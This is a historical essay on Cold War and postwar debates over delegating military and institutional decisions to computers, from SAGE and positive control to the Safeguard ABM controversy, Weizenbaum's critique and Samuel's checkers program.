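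Many in the Air Force thought the money would be better spent on bombers. Brigadier General John Gerhart complained in November 1952 that the service might have to "program billions on defense gadgetry" at the expense of its striking forces. Vandenberg told Congress the following March that a defence that stopped 25 per cent of attackers was already highly capable. He pointed out that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain.

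Vandenberg's comparison was poor. A force that loses 7 per cent of its aircraft on every raid is down to about half its strength after ten raids, so modest losses can defeat a long campaign, but a nuclear attack might need only one raid. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee 2015) describes a 1946 essay in which Louis Ridenour, later the Air Force's first chief scientist, argued that even if the defenders destroyed 90 per cent of the attackers, the rest could wipe out whole cities. But Ridenour's argument also counts against the expensive defence, which was never going to reach 90 per cent, and Vandenberg could reasonably reply that only the threat of retaliation would prevent an attack.

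General Benjamin Chidlaw, who ran the Air Defense Command, did not object to the summer group, but he thought its highly automated system was too far in the future and that its developers should design it for defence against ballistic missiles. For the "here and now", meaning 1955, he preferred a University of Michigan scheme, which took a British system for helping controllers at a single radar station and added electronic links between stations. About 25 centres would each control the air battle in their own area, compared with fewer than ten under MIT's plan.

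Officers would have had to change less under the Michigan system. According to Rozee, its designer deliberately made it a modest update of what they already used, and it relied on analog computers, which represent quantities as voltages or the turning of gears and were familiar from gunsights. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, also attributes the officers' preference to familiarity and caution born of experience more than to stubborn conservatism. The Air Force dropped Michigan in May 1953. The general who informed Chidlaw said this was "for reasons which will not be enumerated here".

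The new Eisenhower administration still had to find the money. Vice President Nixon and the Secretary of State wanted a larger effort, but the Treasury, the budget director and the Secretary of Defense opposed one. In July 1953 another committee estimated that adequate defences would cost $18 to 25 billion over five years. In August the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device. McMullen writes that this apparently ended the remaining opposition within the administration, and on 6 October the National Security Council approved a programme that included automatic data handling.

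### Objections to a machine giving orders

McMullen records no objections from these years to machine autonomy as such. Opponents argued about what the system would cost, when it would be ready, and whether any defence deserved money that could buy bombers. Edwards writes that officers with a tradition of human command found the idea of a machine issuing orders "at best suspicious, at worst anathema". Rozee, who quotes him, adds that the system threatened to make the pilot superfluous. This is quite plausible, but it is a historian's judgement about what officers felt, and the doubts that Rozee documents are mostly about money, delay and reliability. George Valley, the MIT physicist who led the early work, recalled a fear among friendly engineers that was almost the opposite of a fear of machine takeover: they did not believe that digital computers could be reliable enough for such an important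 job.

Opponents of machine autonomy may have had little to object to, since the proposals left the decision to attack with officers. Private misgivings could also have gone unrecorded, so the lack of recorded objections is weak evidence that nobody had misgivings.

The Army came closest to refusing orders from a computer. In December 1955 the Air Force general in charge of continental air defence wanted SAGE to assign targets to individual Army anti-aircraft batteries. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the batteries, objected that the Army would lose control of its own weapons, and that the batteries would have no direction if an enemy jammed the radars or cut the lines. He welcomed information from the Air Force, but wrote that "detailed control will most certainly degrade" his weapons' effectiveness.

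A critic of automation could have made Mickelsen's argument, since it distinguishes a machine that informs a commander from one that directs him. But Mickelsen was resisting another service's computer, and the Army wanted its own fire-control computer, Missile Master. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense gave SAGE control of all the weapons and let the Army keep Missile Master, through which SAGE's commands would pass. The settlement put two computers between the direction centre and the gun crew.

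Senior officers raised the question of machine control only after SAGE was running. Volmar reports a speech that General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's Vice Chief of Staff, gave to its scientific advisers in October 1960. LeMay, who favoured new weapons, expected that one man might some day have only a few minutes to make a decision that changed the path of civilisation. He wanted computers to "stretch seconds into long minutes", and described everything they did as leading up to a human decision. But he also warned that "over-sophistication can lead to the system commanding and controlling the forces".

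LeMay was thinking of a commander bombarded by the system with more facts than he can make sense of, rather than a machine that rebels. The commander would still give the order, but the decision would be his only in a formal sense. His position is close to that of Wiener's patient with ataxia, who has too little information rather than too much.

LeMay's audience had come to hear the results of the Winter Study, in which about 150 people had spent nine months reviewing the Air Force's computer projects, by then well over a dozen. Many of the organisers were veterans of SAGE. Volmar says they worried that designers build unnoticed assumptions into a system, and that these later restrict what people can do in unforeseen situations. They therefore wanted future users to negotiate what a system should do before engineers built it. Their view was a more careful version of the military position,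 because they recognised that designers can narrow a commander's choices even if he keeps every formal power. The study's sponsors disliked its criticism of how the Air Force ran its research and tried to limit the report's circulation.

### Faults in the launch circuits

A rule that only people may launch a weapon depends on the wiring that enforces it. Earnest led the team that had to certify the Bomarc missile to carry a nuclear warhead. They had to show that an accidental launch was extremely improbable on any given day, and that no single person could cause a launch, which would take, in Earnest's words, "at least two berserk people".

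His colleagues had already found one serious fault. Crews could switch the missile site to a test setting and send the missiles simulated firing commands to check their electronics. If someone then switched the site back to its operating setting without resetting each missile, all the missiles would rise from their shelters and fire. Boeing, the manufacturer, quickly corrected the fault.

The certification team found another fault. Two telephone lines ran from the computer to each launch site, and a device at the far end switched to the second line when the first failed. If the second had failed too, the device amplified the noise on it into a random stream of digits. One of the engineers calculated that the stream would contain a firing command after a little over two minutes. A launch also required a direction, a speed and an altitude within a limited time, and noise was very unlikely to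 supply them all, so the missile would stand up and then abort. Two weeks after the team published its analysis, a missile did this at a site in suburban Washington. A simple repair made the device shut down if both lines failed.

Earnest told these as funny stories forty years later, and the certification did work, since the extra commands prevented a launch. Still, nobody had intended for telephone noise to be able to trigger missile commands. The designers had added the second line to make the system more reliable, and had accidentally created a way to bypass the officers. Planners who said that people would remain in command were also relying on engineers to find every such path.

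### Positive control

Bombers made up most of the American nuclear force in the 1950s. An attack might destroy them if they stayed on the ground until it was certain, but they might start a war by mistake if they took off for their targets on a doubtful warning. In 1956 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND proposed a procedure called "fail-safe", which the Air Force later renamed *positive control*. On warning, the bombers would take off and fly towards the Soviet Union. They would turn back at a set point well outside its borders unless they received a coded order to attack, which members of the crew had to check.

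Positive control determines what bomber crews do when communications fail. Suppose a hundred bombers take off on a false alarm and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing its radio. If the crews have orders to attack unless recalled, on average one bomber will miss the recall and go on to its target, and there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Under positive control, a crew that receives no order to attack turns back. In a real war, the same radio failures would keep about one bomber in a hundred out of the attack, which planners could easily accept.

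Positive control is the best answer the military gave to Wiener, although Wohlstetter was not replying to him. In Wiener's argument, the person at the switch fails because he does not learn in time that he should act. Under positive control he did not have to act, because the bombers turned back unless they were ordered to continue. The procedure also allowed more time for the decision, since it moved the point of irreversible harm from take-off to the moment the crews received the order, possibly hours later. A radar or computer error could put aircraft in the air but could not send them to their targets.

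The method depended on slow bombers whose crews could turn around, but nobody could recall a ballistic missile. As missiles took over from bombers in the 1960s, people had to make the irrevocable decision before launch, and if the country adopted launch on warning, they would have to make it within minutes from sensor data. Although a procedure had been enough to allow delay with bombers, planners now had to build missiles that would survive an attack, in concrete silos or submarines, so that a president could wait.

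### Coded locks

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The locks, called *permissive action links*, kept anyone from arming a warhead without the correct code. Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND had recommended locks of this kind in 1958. Members of Congress took up the problem after touring European bases in 1960, where they found American bombs on allied aircraft and little more than an American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off.

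The planners meant the locks to stop an allied government, a deranged officer or a thief. The locks would also have stopped a computer that did not have the code, but the planners did not add them for that reason. In this respect the military view was like Wiener's in 1954, when he thought a machine less dangerous than the people who might use it.

Not all commanders welcomed the locks, because a code that stops an unauthorised attack may also delay an authorised one. The Navy's missile submarines did not have them throughout this period. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking code for those missiles to eight zeros to avoid slowing a launch; the Air Force has denied it. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower had secretly authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him.

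These cases limit what one can infer from the military's attachment to human command. Officers wanted to keep decisions from machines and unauthorised people, but they wanted just as much to be sure the weapons would work when needed. When the two aims conflicted, they sometimes chose speed, though any authority they delegated in advance went to other officers.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a physicist who became one of RAND's best-known strategists, examined the extreme case of handing a nuclear decision to a computer. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he imagined a Doomsday Machine, a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. The computer controlling it would receive reports from hundreds of sensors around the United States and set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn guessed that the machine might cost $10 billion.

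Kahn said that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He thought the Doomsday Machine might well beat any real weapon system on the first five.

The machine works as a deterrent because no person decides whether to retaliate. A president's threat to destroy the world if attacked is hard to believe, because he would gain nothing by carrying it out after the attack. A computer would carry it out regardless. An enemy who knows how the machine works knows that bluffing, delay and mercy are impossible, so he has every reason not to attack. Delegating the decision therefore offered planners more than speed, because giving up the power to change their minds could make a threat believable.

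Kahn still rejected the machine, in large part because no one could intervene if deterrence failed. The machine then "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", he wrote. Replacing the computer with a human decision-maker would not have satisfied him either, since he doubted that any government would pay billions to give a few individuals such power over the world.

Nearly everyone to whom Kahn described the Doomsday Machine rejected it. The exceptions were some scientists and engineers who, he thought, had concentrated too much on making deterrence as effective as possible. The machine is an excellent choice if only deterrence counts, but judging it that way repeats the mistake in Wiener's war game, where a player wins on points and loses the country. Kahn avoided this mistake by also judging designs on control, which he could do because he was comparing them on paper before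 anyone had built one.

Kahn also considered a version of the machine that would punish smaller offences. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected one, with no possibility of appeal. He pointed out that the Soviets would hurry to build their own machine, that the two lists might conflict, and that the two sides might read the same rule differently.

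Kahn's example is so extreme that a planner could reject it and still accept many other automatic systems. Few people would build a device to kill everyone, but a government might be more tempted by one that only passes on an order to retaliate when its leaders may be dead, as the Soviet Union later was with its Perimeter system.

### A choice with less time to make it

The strongest military argument is that delegation is a design choice. A computer can launch a missile only if someone has connected it to the missile and arranged for its output to be treated as an order. Commanders have good reasons to refuse. They are responsible for the result, which at worst would be an unintended nuclear war. An enemy who learned how an automatic system worked might be able to trick it. In a crisis, a leader would also want to be able to threaten, wait or compromise, and a machine that acts by itself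 takes those options away. This argument doesn't depend on machines being stupid or lacking a will, so it could still hold if machines improved enough to undermine Samuel's or Dreyfus's arguments. In both SAGE and positive control, planners kept the decision for people when they had a choice.

Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York questioned how long people would remain in command. Wiesner had been Kennedy's science adviser and had supported coded locks on nuclear weapons. York had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and then all the Pentagon's research. In *National Security and the Nuclear-Test Ban*, published in *Scientific American* in October 1964, they argued that the arms race was producing "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", and that the problem had no technical solution. They warned that as response times grew shorter, machines would make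 more of the decisions.

Their warning holds even if no commander wants automation. Each side buys faster and more accurate missiles for its own reasons, which leaves the other side less time to decide. An officer with three hours can insist on checking the computer's output, but with five minutes he can check very little, and a planner may conclude that a person at that point adds delay without adding judgement. Delegating the decision is still a choice, but the enemy has helped to determine how risky it is to leave it with a person.

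The military's reply was to build forces that did not need a quick decision. A submarine on patrol could retaliate a day after an attack as well as a minute after it, which eased the pressure on everyone else to decide quickly. As long as such forces survived, leaders could refuse to delegate without risking their ability to strike back. Missile defence did not allow the same delay. Fighters had hours to meet a bomber, but a weapon meant to destroy an incoming warhead had only minutes, and would miss it if leaders waited until the facts were clear. Wiesner and York's argument therefore applied most strongly to anti-ballistic missiles, which Congress and the scientists were fighting over by the end of the decade.

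## The case that people would hand decisions to machines

In 1969 professional programmers objected to the plan for missile defence. They thought the government was about to give a computer a decision that it could not be trusted to make and that nobody would have time to check. Their objection did not depend on machines becoming intelligent. An engineer and a psychologist had described the general danger in 1962.

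### Johnson and Kobler's warning

David Johnson, an electrical engineer, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist, both at the University of Washington, published an article in *Science* in November 1962. History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship* reprints its opening and conclusions. Johnson and Kobler started from Wiener's warning that a machine might win on points even if the nation did not survive, and asked what people would have to do to prove him wrong. They considered the spread of computers inevitable and necessary, but noted that the president of a machine accountants' association expected machines to make 80 to 90 per cent of executive decisions in American industry before long.

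Johnson and Kobler thought people were most tempted to rely on a computer when they were least able to judge its answer. An engineer calculating the load on a beam knows what a right answer would be, but an official deciding policy often does not. He feels uneasy about his own performance and would like a neat solution. The computer gives him one by solving only the part of the problem that can be put into numbers, as when it chooses a highway route without considering how the place looks. Its output has an "aura of respectability", so he feels it has brought him closer to the right answer than his own judgement would have. Wiener blamed laziness for handing such decisions to machines, but on Johnson and Kobler's account a conscientious official is also at risk, because self-doubt makes the machine attractive to him.

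In *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (1977), Abbe Mowshowitz described the same change in whole organisations. When an office brings in a computer system, its staff turn policy issues into technical questions. They spend their time on means, which the system can analyse, and have fewer occasions to ask what the ends should be.

Burck reported in *Fortune* that Johnson and Kobler also thought computers encouraged people to escape responsibility. Someone who makes a hard decision hesitates over it and has to live with the choice, but a computer produces its result without "obsessive hesitation", and whoever follows it can feel that he has not really decided anything. Even scientists who knew the machine's limits might begin to trust it with every kind of problem because it had worked so well on narrow ones.

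Johnson and Kobler feared that computers in military systems would react so quickly that the officers who nominally made the judgements would have no time to make them.

Ulric Neisser, the MIT psychologist, told *Fortune* that people could count on even a perfectly working computer only in the situations its programmer anticipated, whereas they expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing in circumstances that nobody foresaw. He thought this limitation did little harm in technical work, where success is easy to define, but that the standards for social, military or moral decisions are as subtle as human thinking itself.

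Johnson and Kobler proposed that no mechanised system should act on people "without intervening realistic human processing". The rule depends on the word "realistic", but they did not say how much time or knowledge a reviewer needs. A clerk who initials every printout without checking it would nominally satisfy the rule. They ended with Butler's question of whether man might become a parasite on the machines, an "affectionate machine tickling aphid", and hoped that people would always be able to answer no.

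### Foolish owners and smart competitors

Burck considered these warnings one-sided. He wrote that Johnson and Kobler had argued from supposition and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. Some computer specialists complained that the pair must think computer owners "vastly stupid" or bent on destroying themselves. Burck added that programming a problem forces people to state it more carefully than they ever have, so they can hardly overlook what their program leaves out.

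That last point is true of the person who writes the program, but much less true of the manager who receives the result five years later, and Johnson and Kobler were worried about the manager.

Burck's best argument was that most computers belonged to businesses, and a company that let a machine's neat judgements replace its own would be vulnerable to smarter rivals. This argument works where bad decisions soon lead to losses. For example, a shop that lets a faulty program order its stock will have empty shelves within weeks and lose customers.

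In other conditions, competition encourages companies to hand decisions to machines. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a year by computer and pays $5 to have a person review each one. The reviewers catch 20 mistakes a year, each of which would have cost the company $1,000. The company spends $50,000 to save $20,000, so it does better without them. If each mistake would also have cost a customer $4,000, the reviewers prevent $100,000 of harm for $50,000, but most of that benefit goes to customers rather than the company. A rival that keeps its reviewers as a matter of conscience has higher costs and may have to raise its prices.

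The incentive to skip review is stronger when disasters are rare. If an unreviewed system ruins its owner once in fifty years, firms that skip review can undersell careful ones for decades before anyone learns which policy was better. A manager who uses the same program as everyone else in the industry is also fairly safe from blame when it fails. Burck was right that competition punishes foolish owners, but the owners in these examples have sensible reasons for what they do.

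Between hostile states, the pressure to hand decisions to machines comes from lack of time rather than from cost, as Wiesner and York warned. Burck mentioned that military experts were already studying the problem of speed. Five years later the Nixon administration proposed a system in which this problem was extreme.

### What Safeguard's computers had to do

President Nixon announced the Safeguard anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system on 14 March 1969. It replaced a Johnson administration plan to put nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities, which had alarmed residents. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) describes a programme of up to twelve sites. The first two, in Montana and North Dakota, would protect Minuteman missiles in their silos from a Soviet attack. The full system was also meant to protect the population against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

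A long-range radar would detect approaching objects, and its computer would calculate their paths and classify them. According to *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD SYSTEM* of the Bell Laboratories project history, that computer would then send the results to the missile site, where a second computer combined them with readings from the site's own radar. The computers also controlled the radars, choosing each beam's direction and frequency. The site tracked the targets and guided two kinds of interceptor to them. Spartan was to destroy warheads in space, at altitudes up to 100 miles. Sprint, which accelerated extremely fast, was to intercept the rest inside the atmosphere, after air resistance had stripped away the lightweight decoys.

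An intercontinental warhead travels at about four miles a second and comes down at a slant, so it takes roughly a minute to reach the ground from 100 miles up. The Sprint interceptor could use only the last part of that minute. The whole engagement would last some minutes from the first radar contact, and in that time the computers had to distinguish warheads from decoys when there might be many of both.

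The designers took great care to guard against breakdowns. The computer at a missile site had ten processing units, and *Chapter 11. DATA PROCESSING SYSTEM* of the same history explains that the system included a spare for each main type of component. The spares protect against broken parts but not against a mistake in the program, because a spare processor runs the same program and makes the same mistake.

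Programmers normally find such mistakes by running a system under the conditions it was built for, but they could not do this with Safeguard. A full test would have required exploding nuclear warheads in and above the atmosphere, which the 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited. Even a full test would have used an attack the engineers designed themselves, which would have differed from one planned by the Soviets.

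### Computer Professionals Against ABM

Daniel McCracken, a well-known author of programming textbooks, argued against the Safeguard anti-missile system in a letter that Computers and Automation printed in July 1969. He compared it to an airline reservation system that its builders test for five years on made-up data. The reservation system then has to serve its first twenty live customers, who arrive without warning, in seven seconds and without a single failure. He saw little point in building Safeguard unless radar, computers and weapons together were at least 90 per cent effective. If all three have to work and they fail independently, each must be nearly 97 per cent reliable to reach that figure.

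Real airline systems gave him some support. On the first day of American Airlines' computerised reservations, about two hundred people were milling around the airline's area at LaGuardia airport, most of them with nearly worthless reservations. The airline could apologise and correct the program overnight.

McCracken opposed the ABM as a pointless escalation and a waste of money, though he made clear that he was not a pacifist. When looking for allies, however, he stressed that it was "bad computing". About 150 computer professionals joined his group, Computer Professionals Against ABM. Its executive committee included Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT and Paul Armer. Armer had argued in 1963 that having to follow instructions put no known limit on what a machine could do, and by 1969 he was worried about the instructions people were about to give one.

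The group compared Safeguard to a computer that would take over the whole country's air traffic control at an unspecified moment, with no trial period and no smaller system to build on. Safeguard would be even harder because nobody could define exactly what it had to do. The members concluded that its computers probably could not be made to work.

They also argued that the computer would have "virtually all of the decision-making power", since a president or senior officer would have almost no time to review its actions. A programming error or a misread radar echo from a harmless object might make it fire when no attack was under way. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so a false firing could destroy American cities or look to another country like an act of war. A warning radar had already mistaken the moon for a missile attack.

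The two failures they feared, missing a real attack and firing when there was none, are hard to reduce at the same time. If programmers set the computer to require stronger evidence before it fires, it will fire at fewer harmless objects but let more warheads through. In a slower system, a person could examine the doubtful cases. Safeguard did give commanders a role, since its sites reported to a national centre that could send them orders. But a commander without time to judge each case can only decide beforehand what the system may do, and then depends on the computer to recognise the case when it comes.

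J. C. R. Licklider, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, explained the group's pessimism through the history of SAGE. Its builders had underestimated the programming by six thousand man-years, at a time when the world had about a thousand programmers. The work stayed on schedule until a few weeks before the first full test, then slipped by a year, and then by another. Licklider denied that incompetence was the cause. Every complex program contained errors, he wrote, and correcting one often exposed another. He thought engineers could master such a program, though never perfect it, if they used it constantly where errors did little harm and repaired it as they went, but an ABM system would sit idle for years and then have to work the first time it was used.

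He also saw a dilemma in keeping people in charge. Operators who wait years for an attack that never comes lose their readiness, and he had heard that SAGE crews were bypassing the electronics and working much as they had in the Second World War. Designers who try to solve this by making the system fully automatic "give up human control over the crucial decisions". Planners who promised that a human would stay in command rarely mentioned that long waiting makes operators less ready to act.

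### How the defenders answered

Supporters of Safeguard replied that engineers had been testing its parts for years. The 1970 article *Ballistic-Missile Defense* conceded that some features could be fully measured only after deployment, but said that most had gone through a long programme of research and trials. A prototype of the missile-site radar was already tracking targets over the Pacific, and a four-processor version of the computer stood beside it.

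They also argued that delay was dangerous. The Harvard Crimson's *1976 or Bust* reported a warning from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, that new Soviet missiles could destroy all but 50 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles if they were left undefended. If Congress refused the money that year, he said, the country would have no defence until 1976, and would then have "too little, too late". This is a serious argument for having a defence, but it doesn't show that this one would work.

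Nixon answered the complaint about testing more directly. The former astronaut John Glenn had called the ABM a false hope because no one knew whether it worked. According to Spinardi, Nixon read this and asked whether Glenn had known that "the first space shot would absolutely work". People do have to use new machines before they are certain of them, but the space agency launched when it was ready, one craft at a time, with the original engineers present. It also learned from each flight, whereas nobody could expect to learn from a first nuclear attack and do better in the second.

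Foster also said that an outside committee had found the equipment would do the job the Pentagon wanted. Sidney Drell, a physicist who sat on the committee, objected that it had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. When senators asked for independent scientists who favoured the system, the Secretary of Defense sent a list of names. Three of the men on the list, including Edward Teller, testified in support of deployment but did not try to rebut the technical objections. Teller saw Safeguard as a first step towards a much larger defence.

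On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on a motion to stop the system, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie by voting against the motion.

### From approval to withdrawal

Safeguard went better as an engineering project than its critics had expected. McCracken's group had said that the computers probably could not be made to work, but they worked as far as anyone could test them. Spinardi finds that the project kept reasonably well to its budget and schedule, and that the missiles, radars and software apparently performed satisfactorily in tests. *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975) gives most attention to how the builders organised software production, which Licklider had thought most likely to delay everything else.

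The more damaging doubts were about whether the tests measured the right thing. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the administration that the system would meet its technical specifications but that its contribution to military missions would be "very slight". One Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only about 20 Minutemen from an all-out attack. Much of the problem was that each site depended on a single missile-site radar, taken over from the earlier plan to defend against China, and would be blind if a Soviet attack destroyed it. Bell and the Army made these assessments in confidence, but critics had already attacked the radars' vulnerability in the congressional hearings of 1969.

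Bell's verdict is close to Wiener's literal-goal argument. The engineers met the specification, but it did not capture what the country needed. The group was therefore more justified in complaining that nobody could define the task exactly than in predicting that the computers would fail.

The North Dakota site was declared fully operational on 28 September 1975, after arms-control agreements had limited each side to one site. Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976. By then it had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. It was never attacked and never fired by mistake, but it was on duty for only a few months, too short a time to show much about the risk of a mistaken launch. Opponents had warned that the momentum would be unstoppable once production started. The shutdown counts against that common fear about automation,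 because the government was able to switch off an automatic defence even after spending so much on it.

Critics were still making the argument about software after the system was gone. In 1981, a group of researchers in California, including the former SAGE engineer Severo Ornstein, formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how the organisation opposed President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space by arguing that programming errors were likely. Its members disagreed over whether to call such systems unworkable or simply wrong.

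### Whether programmers should speak out

McCracken had faced the same choice, and the correspondence in Edmund Berkeley's magazine shows why he preferred technical grounds. Berkeley, the author of *Giant Brains*, had been printing articles on the social responsibility of computer people since at least 1958. In April 1969 he published an editorial, "The Misdirection of Defense", and one reader, who ran data processing for a school system, replied that a profession that shuts out social responsibility has lost most of its perspective.

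Others were furious. William Harrison, a computer professional for twelve years, wrote to Computers and Automation that a programmer in the State Department was no better qualified to comment on foreign policy than the electrician who worked there. He thought his colleagues should speak about subjects they knew, such as data banks and dishonest computer schools, and objected to their using a professional body to lend prestige to private opinions. Vernon Maruska, an engineer in Houston, wanted laws against the misuse of personal data but suspected that left-wing "intellectuals" had infiltrated the profession. The president of a California company cancelled his subscription because the magazine had carried an advertisement from a peace group. Berkeley removed him from the list and said he could not remember refusing an advertisement in eighteen years.

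Berkeley accepted Harrison's premise that knowing about computers does not make anyone an expert on war, but denied that this obliged computer people to keep quiet. He had resigned from an insurance company after a vice president told him in 1948 that only the company's president could speak publicly about future catastrophes, including nuclear weapons. He called computer people "technological trustees for society", with a special responsibility for the proper handling of information.

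Harrison's objection works well against a resolution on Vietnam, which some members wanted the Association for Computing Machinery to adopt. It hardly applies to the ABM, because programmers understood better than generals whether an untested program could be trusted. That May the association's council voted about 17 to 4 to work on a plan for a committee on the social implications of computing. The profession was divided partly over politics and partly over where technical knowledge ends, and the letter-writers seldom separated the two.

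### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum went further than the rest of McCracken's committee. At a RAND symposium in 1965, he had already called computers potentially dangerous instruments and complained that few others would admit it. His best-known program, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed remarks back into questions. It understood nothing, and he was dismayed that people confided in it and that psychiatrists proposed to automate therapy.

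In a 1972 *Science* article, and at greater length in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that the largest programs had outgrown anyone's understanding. Teams write such a program over many years, adding rules of thumb and repairs as problems come up. By the time it is in regular use, most of the original programmers have left, and no single person can explain why it produces the results it does. The staff add to it rather than change it, because they fear that any large alteration may stop the whole system working. Wiener had foreseen that people might understand a machine too late to correct it, and Weizenbaum thought this had already happened in ordinary offices, with programs that did not learn.

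Many engineers shared the worry, though they were less alarmed. Later in the decade, a vice president of the computer manufacturer Burroughs said the industry's most serious problem was that large programs were incomprehensible.

No single person understands a government department or a large bank either, a point Wiener made when he called such organisations machines of flesh and blood. But an organisation contains people who can notice an absurd result and refuse to act on it, or at least explain their part in the decision. Replacing them with programs, usually for good reasons of cost, removes these safeguards one at a time.

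### Decisions a computer should not make

Weizenbaum's other argument would apply even to a program that everyone understood. He allowed that artificial intelligence might be possible, but held that people should never give it certain decisions. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished *deciding*, a calculation that can ultimately be programmed, from *choosing*, which is the product of judgement. He thought the capacity to choose is what makes people human. He argued that computers should not make important decisions because they would always lack qualities such as compassion and wisdom.

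Weizenbaum wanted to forbid some uses of computers however well they performed, whereas Dreyfus's case would fail if computers learned to do what he said they could not. But Weizenbaum's reason, that computers lack compassion and wisdom, is also a claim about what they can do. A critic can reply that a machine might one day judge more wisely and more kindly than a tired magistrate. To answer this, Weizenbaum needed a reason that would hold even if the machine judged well. One such reason is that a person sentenced to prison is owed a decision by someone who can answer for it and who knows what prison would mean. This reason applies only to decisions in which it matters who decides, so relying on it means giving up the general claim about important decisions.

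John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and led research on it at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976 under the title *An Unreasonable Book* and called it "moralistic and incoherent". Weizenbaum had quoted him as asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answering "nothing". McCarthy stood by this but added that telling the computer might take a long time. His larger complaint was that Weizenbaum condemned whole lines of research without stating clearly which acts were wrong or why. He thought moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authorities to use it to suppress whatever they dislike. A less hostile reviewer regretted that the book's harsh attacks on researchers distracted readers from some important concerns.

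McCarthy was right to ask for a clear rule. "Important decisions" could include a diagnosis or the control of a power station, and banning machines from those might lead to deaths. His answer about judges is weaker because it concerns what a computer could know, while Weizenbaum asked whether it should have the power to sentence anyone. A spectator at a trial, for example, may know everything the judge knows and still have no right to pass sentence.

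James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, wanted to avoid both "computerphilia and computerphobia", and proposed that the answer should depend in large part on evidence of how well computers decide and what follows when they do. This is sensible for medical diagnosis, where doctors can compare thousands of a program's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. Anyone deciding whether to trust a system like Safeguard had to do so without such a record, because there would be none until the first attack or false alarm.

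## Does a machine do only what its programmers intend?

Samuel and the programmers who opposed Safeguard agreed that a computer follows its program. Samuel found this reassuring. McCracken's group found it alarming, because the program would contain mistakes and the computer would follow those as well. They could draw opposite conclusions from the same fact because "a machine does only what it is told" can mean three different things:

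1. *Execution*: the machine carries out its instructions.
2. *Foresight*: its makers can foresee what will follow from those instructions.
3. *Approval*: its makers want what follows.

Any computer in working order executes the instructions it is given. Burck told *Fortune*'s readers that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". But Turing had pointed out in 1950 that someone can know a set of instructions without knowing its consequences.

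Foreseeing a result is different from approving of it. A company that sells a program with known faults expects some results it does not want, and a programmer may enjoy a clever move that he did not expect his program to make.

A machine that reliably carries out its program is safe only if its makers can also foresee the result or are certain to like it. If they foresee a bad result, they can decline to start the machine, and they do not need foresight if they are certain to like whatever it does. Without either assurance, the machine may reliably do something nobody expected or wanted.

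Samuel replied to Wiener that a machine has only its programmer's intentions and "subsidiary intentions" derived from them. His argument proves that the machine carries out its program, but it assumes that the programmer intended the results. People do not normally intend everything that follows from what they intend. A farmer who digs a well to get water may dry up his neighbour's, but that loss is not a subsidiary intention just because it followed from his plan.

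### How the checkers program chose a move

Samuel's checkers program is a fair test of all three claims because he and Wiener both used it as evidence and because *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes it in great detail. Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and finished the first version that learned in 1955, according to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's machine learning textbook.

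On each turn, the program worked out its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. In the opening it usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. It looked further along any line in which a capture was pending, up to a limit of twenty moves. It then scored the final position of each line and, like the chess program in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, picked the move that left it best placed after the opponent's best replies. Each move took about thirty seconds.

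The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> + …

Each feature *f* compared the two sides, for example on how many squares they could move to or how well they held the centre, and its weight *w* set how much it counted. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and a separate term for the number of pieces. He admitted that he could not define some of the ideas expert players seemed to use, and that he had found some of his own features more or less by accident.

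### Two ways of learning

The program's simpler way of learning was to store positions with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position, that position's score already reflected a further three moves, so the program was in effect looking six ahead. It then stored the improved score for use in later games. Samuel's tape eventually held about 53,000 positions. With these, the program played a very good opening and avoided most of the obvious traps at the end, but its middle game hardly improved. He estimated that a real improvement there would take at least twenty times as many positions, or more than a million.

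The second way was to adjust the weights. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha recorded the score it gave each position and compared it with the score it found by looking ahead from its next turn. If the later score was higher, Alpha had undervalued the position, so it gave more weight to the features that counted in the position's favour and less to those that counted against it. If the later score was lower, it did the reverse. It also replaced features that seemed useless with others from the reserve list.

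Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta used Alpha's weights in the next game. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's heaviest weight to zero, a crude way to push it toward different weights when it had stopped improving.

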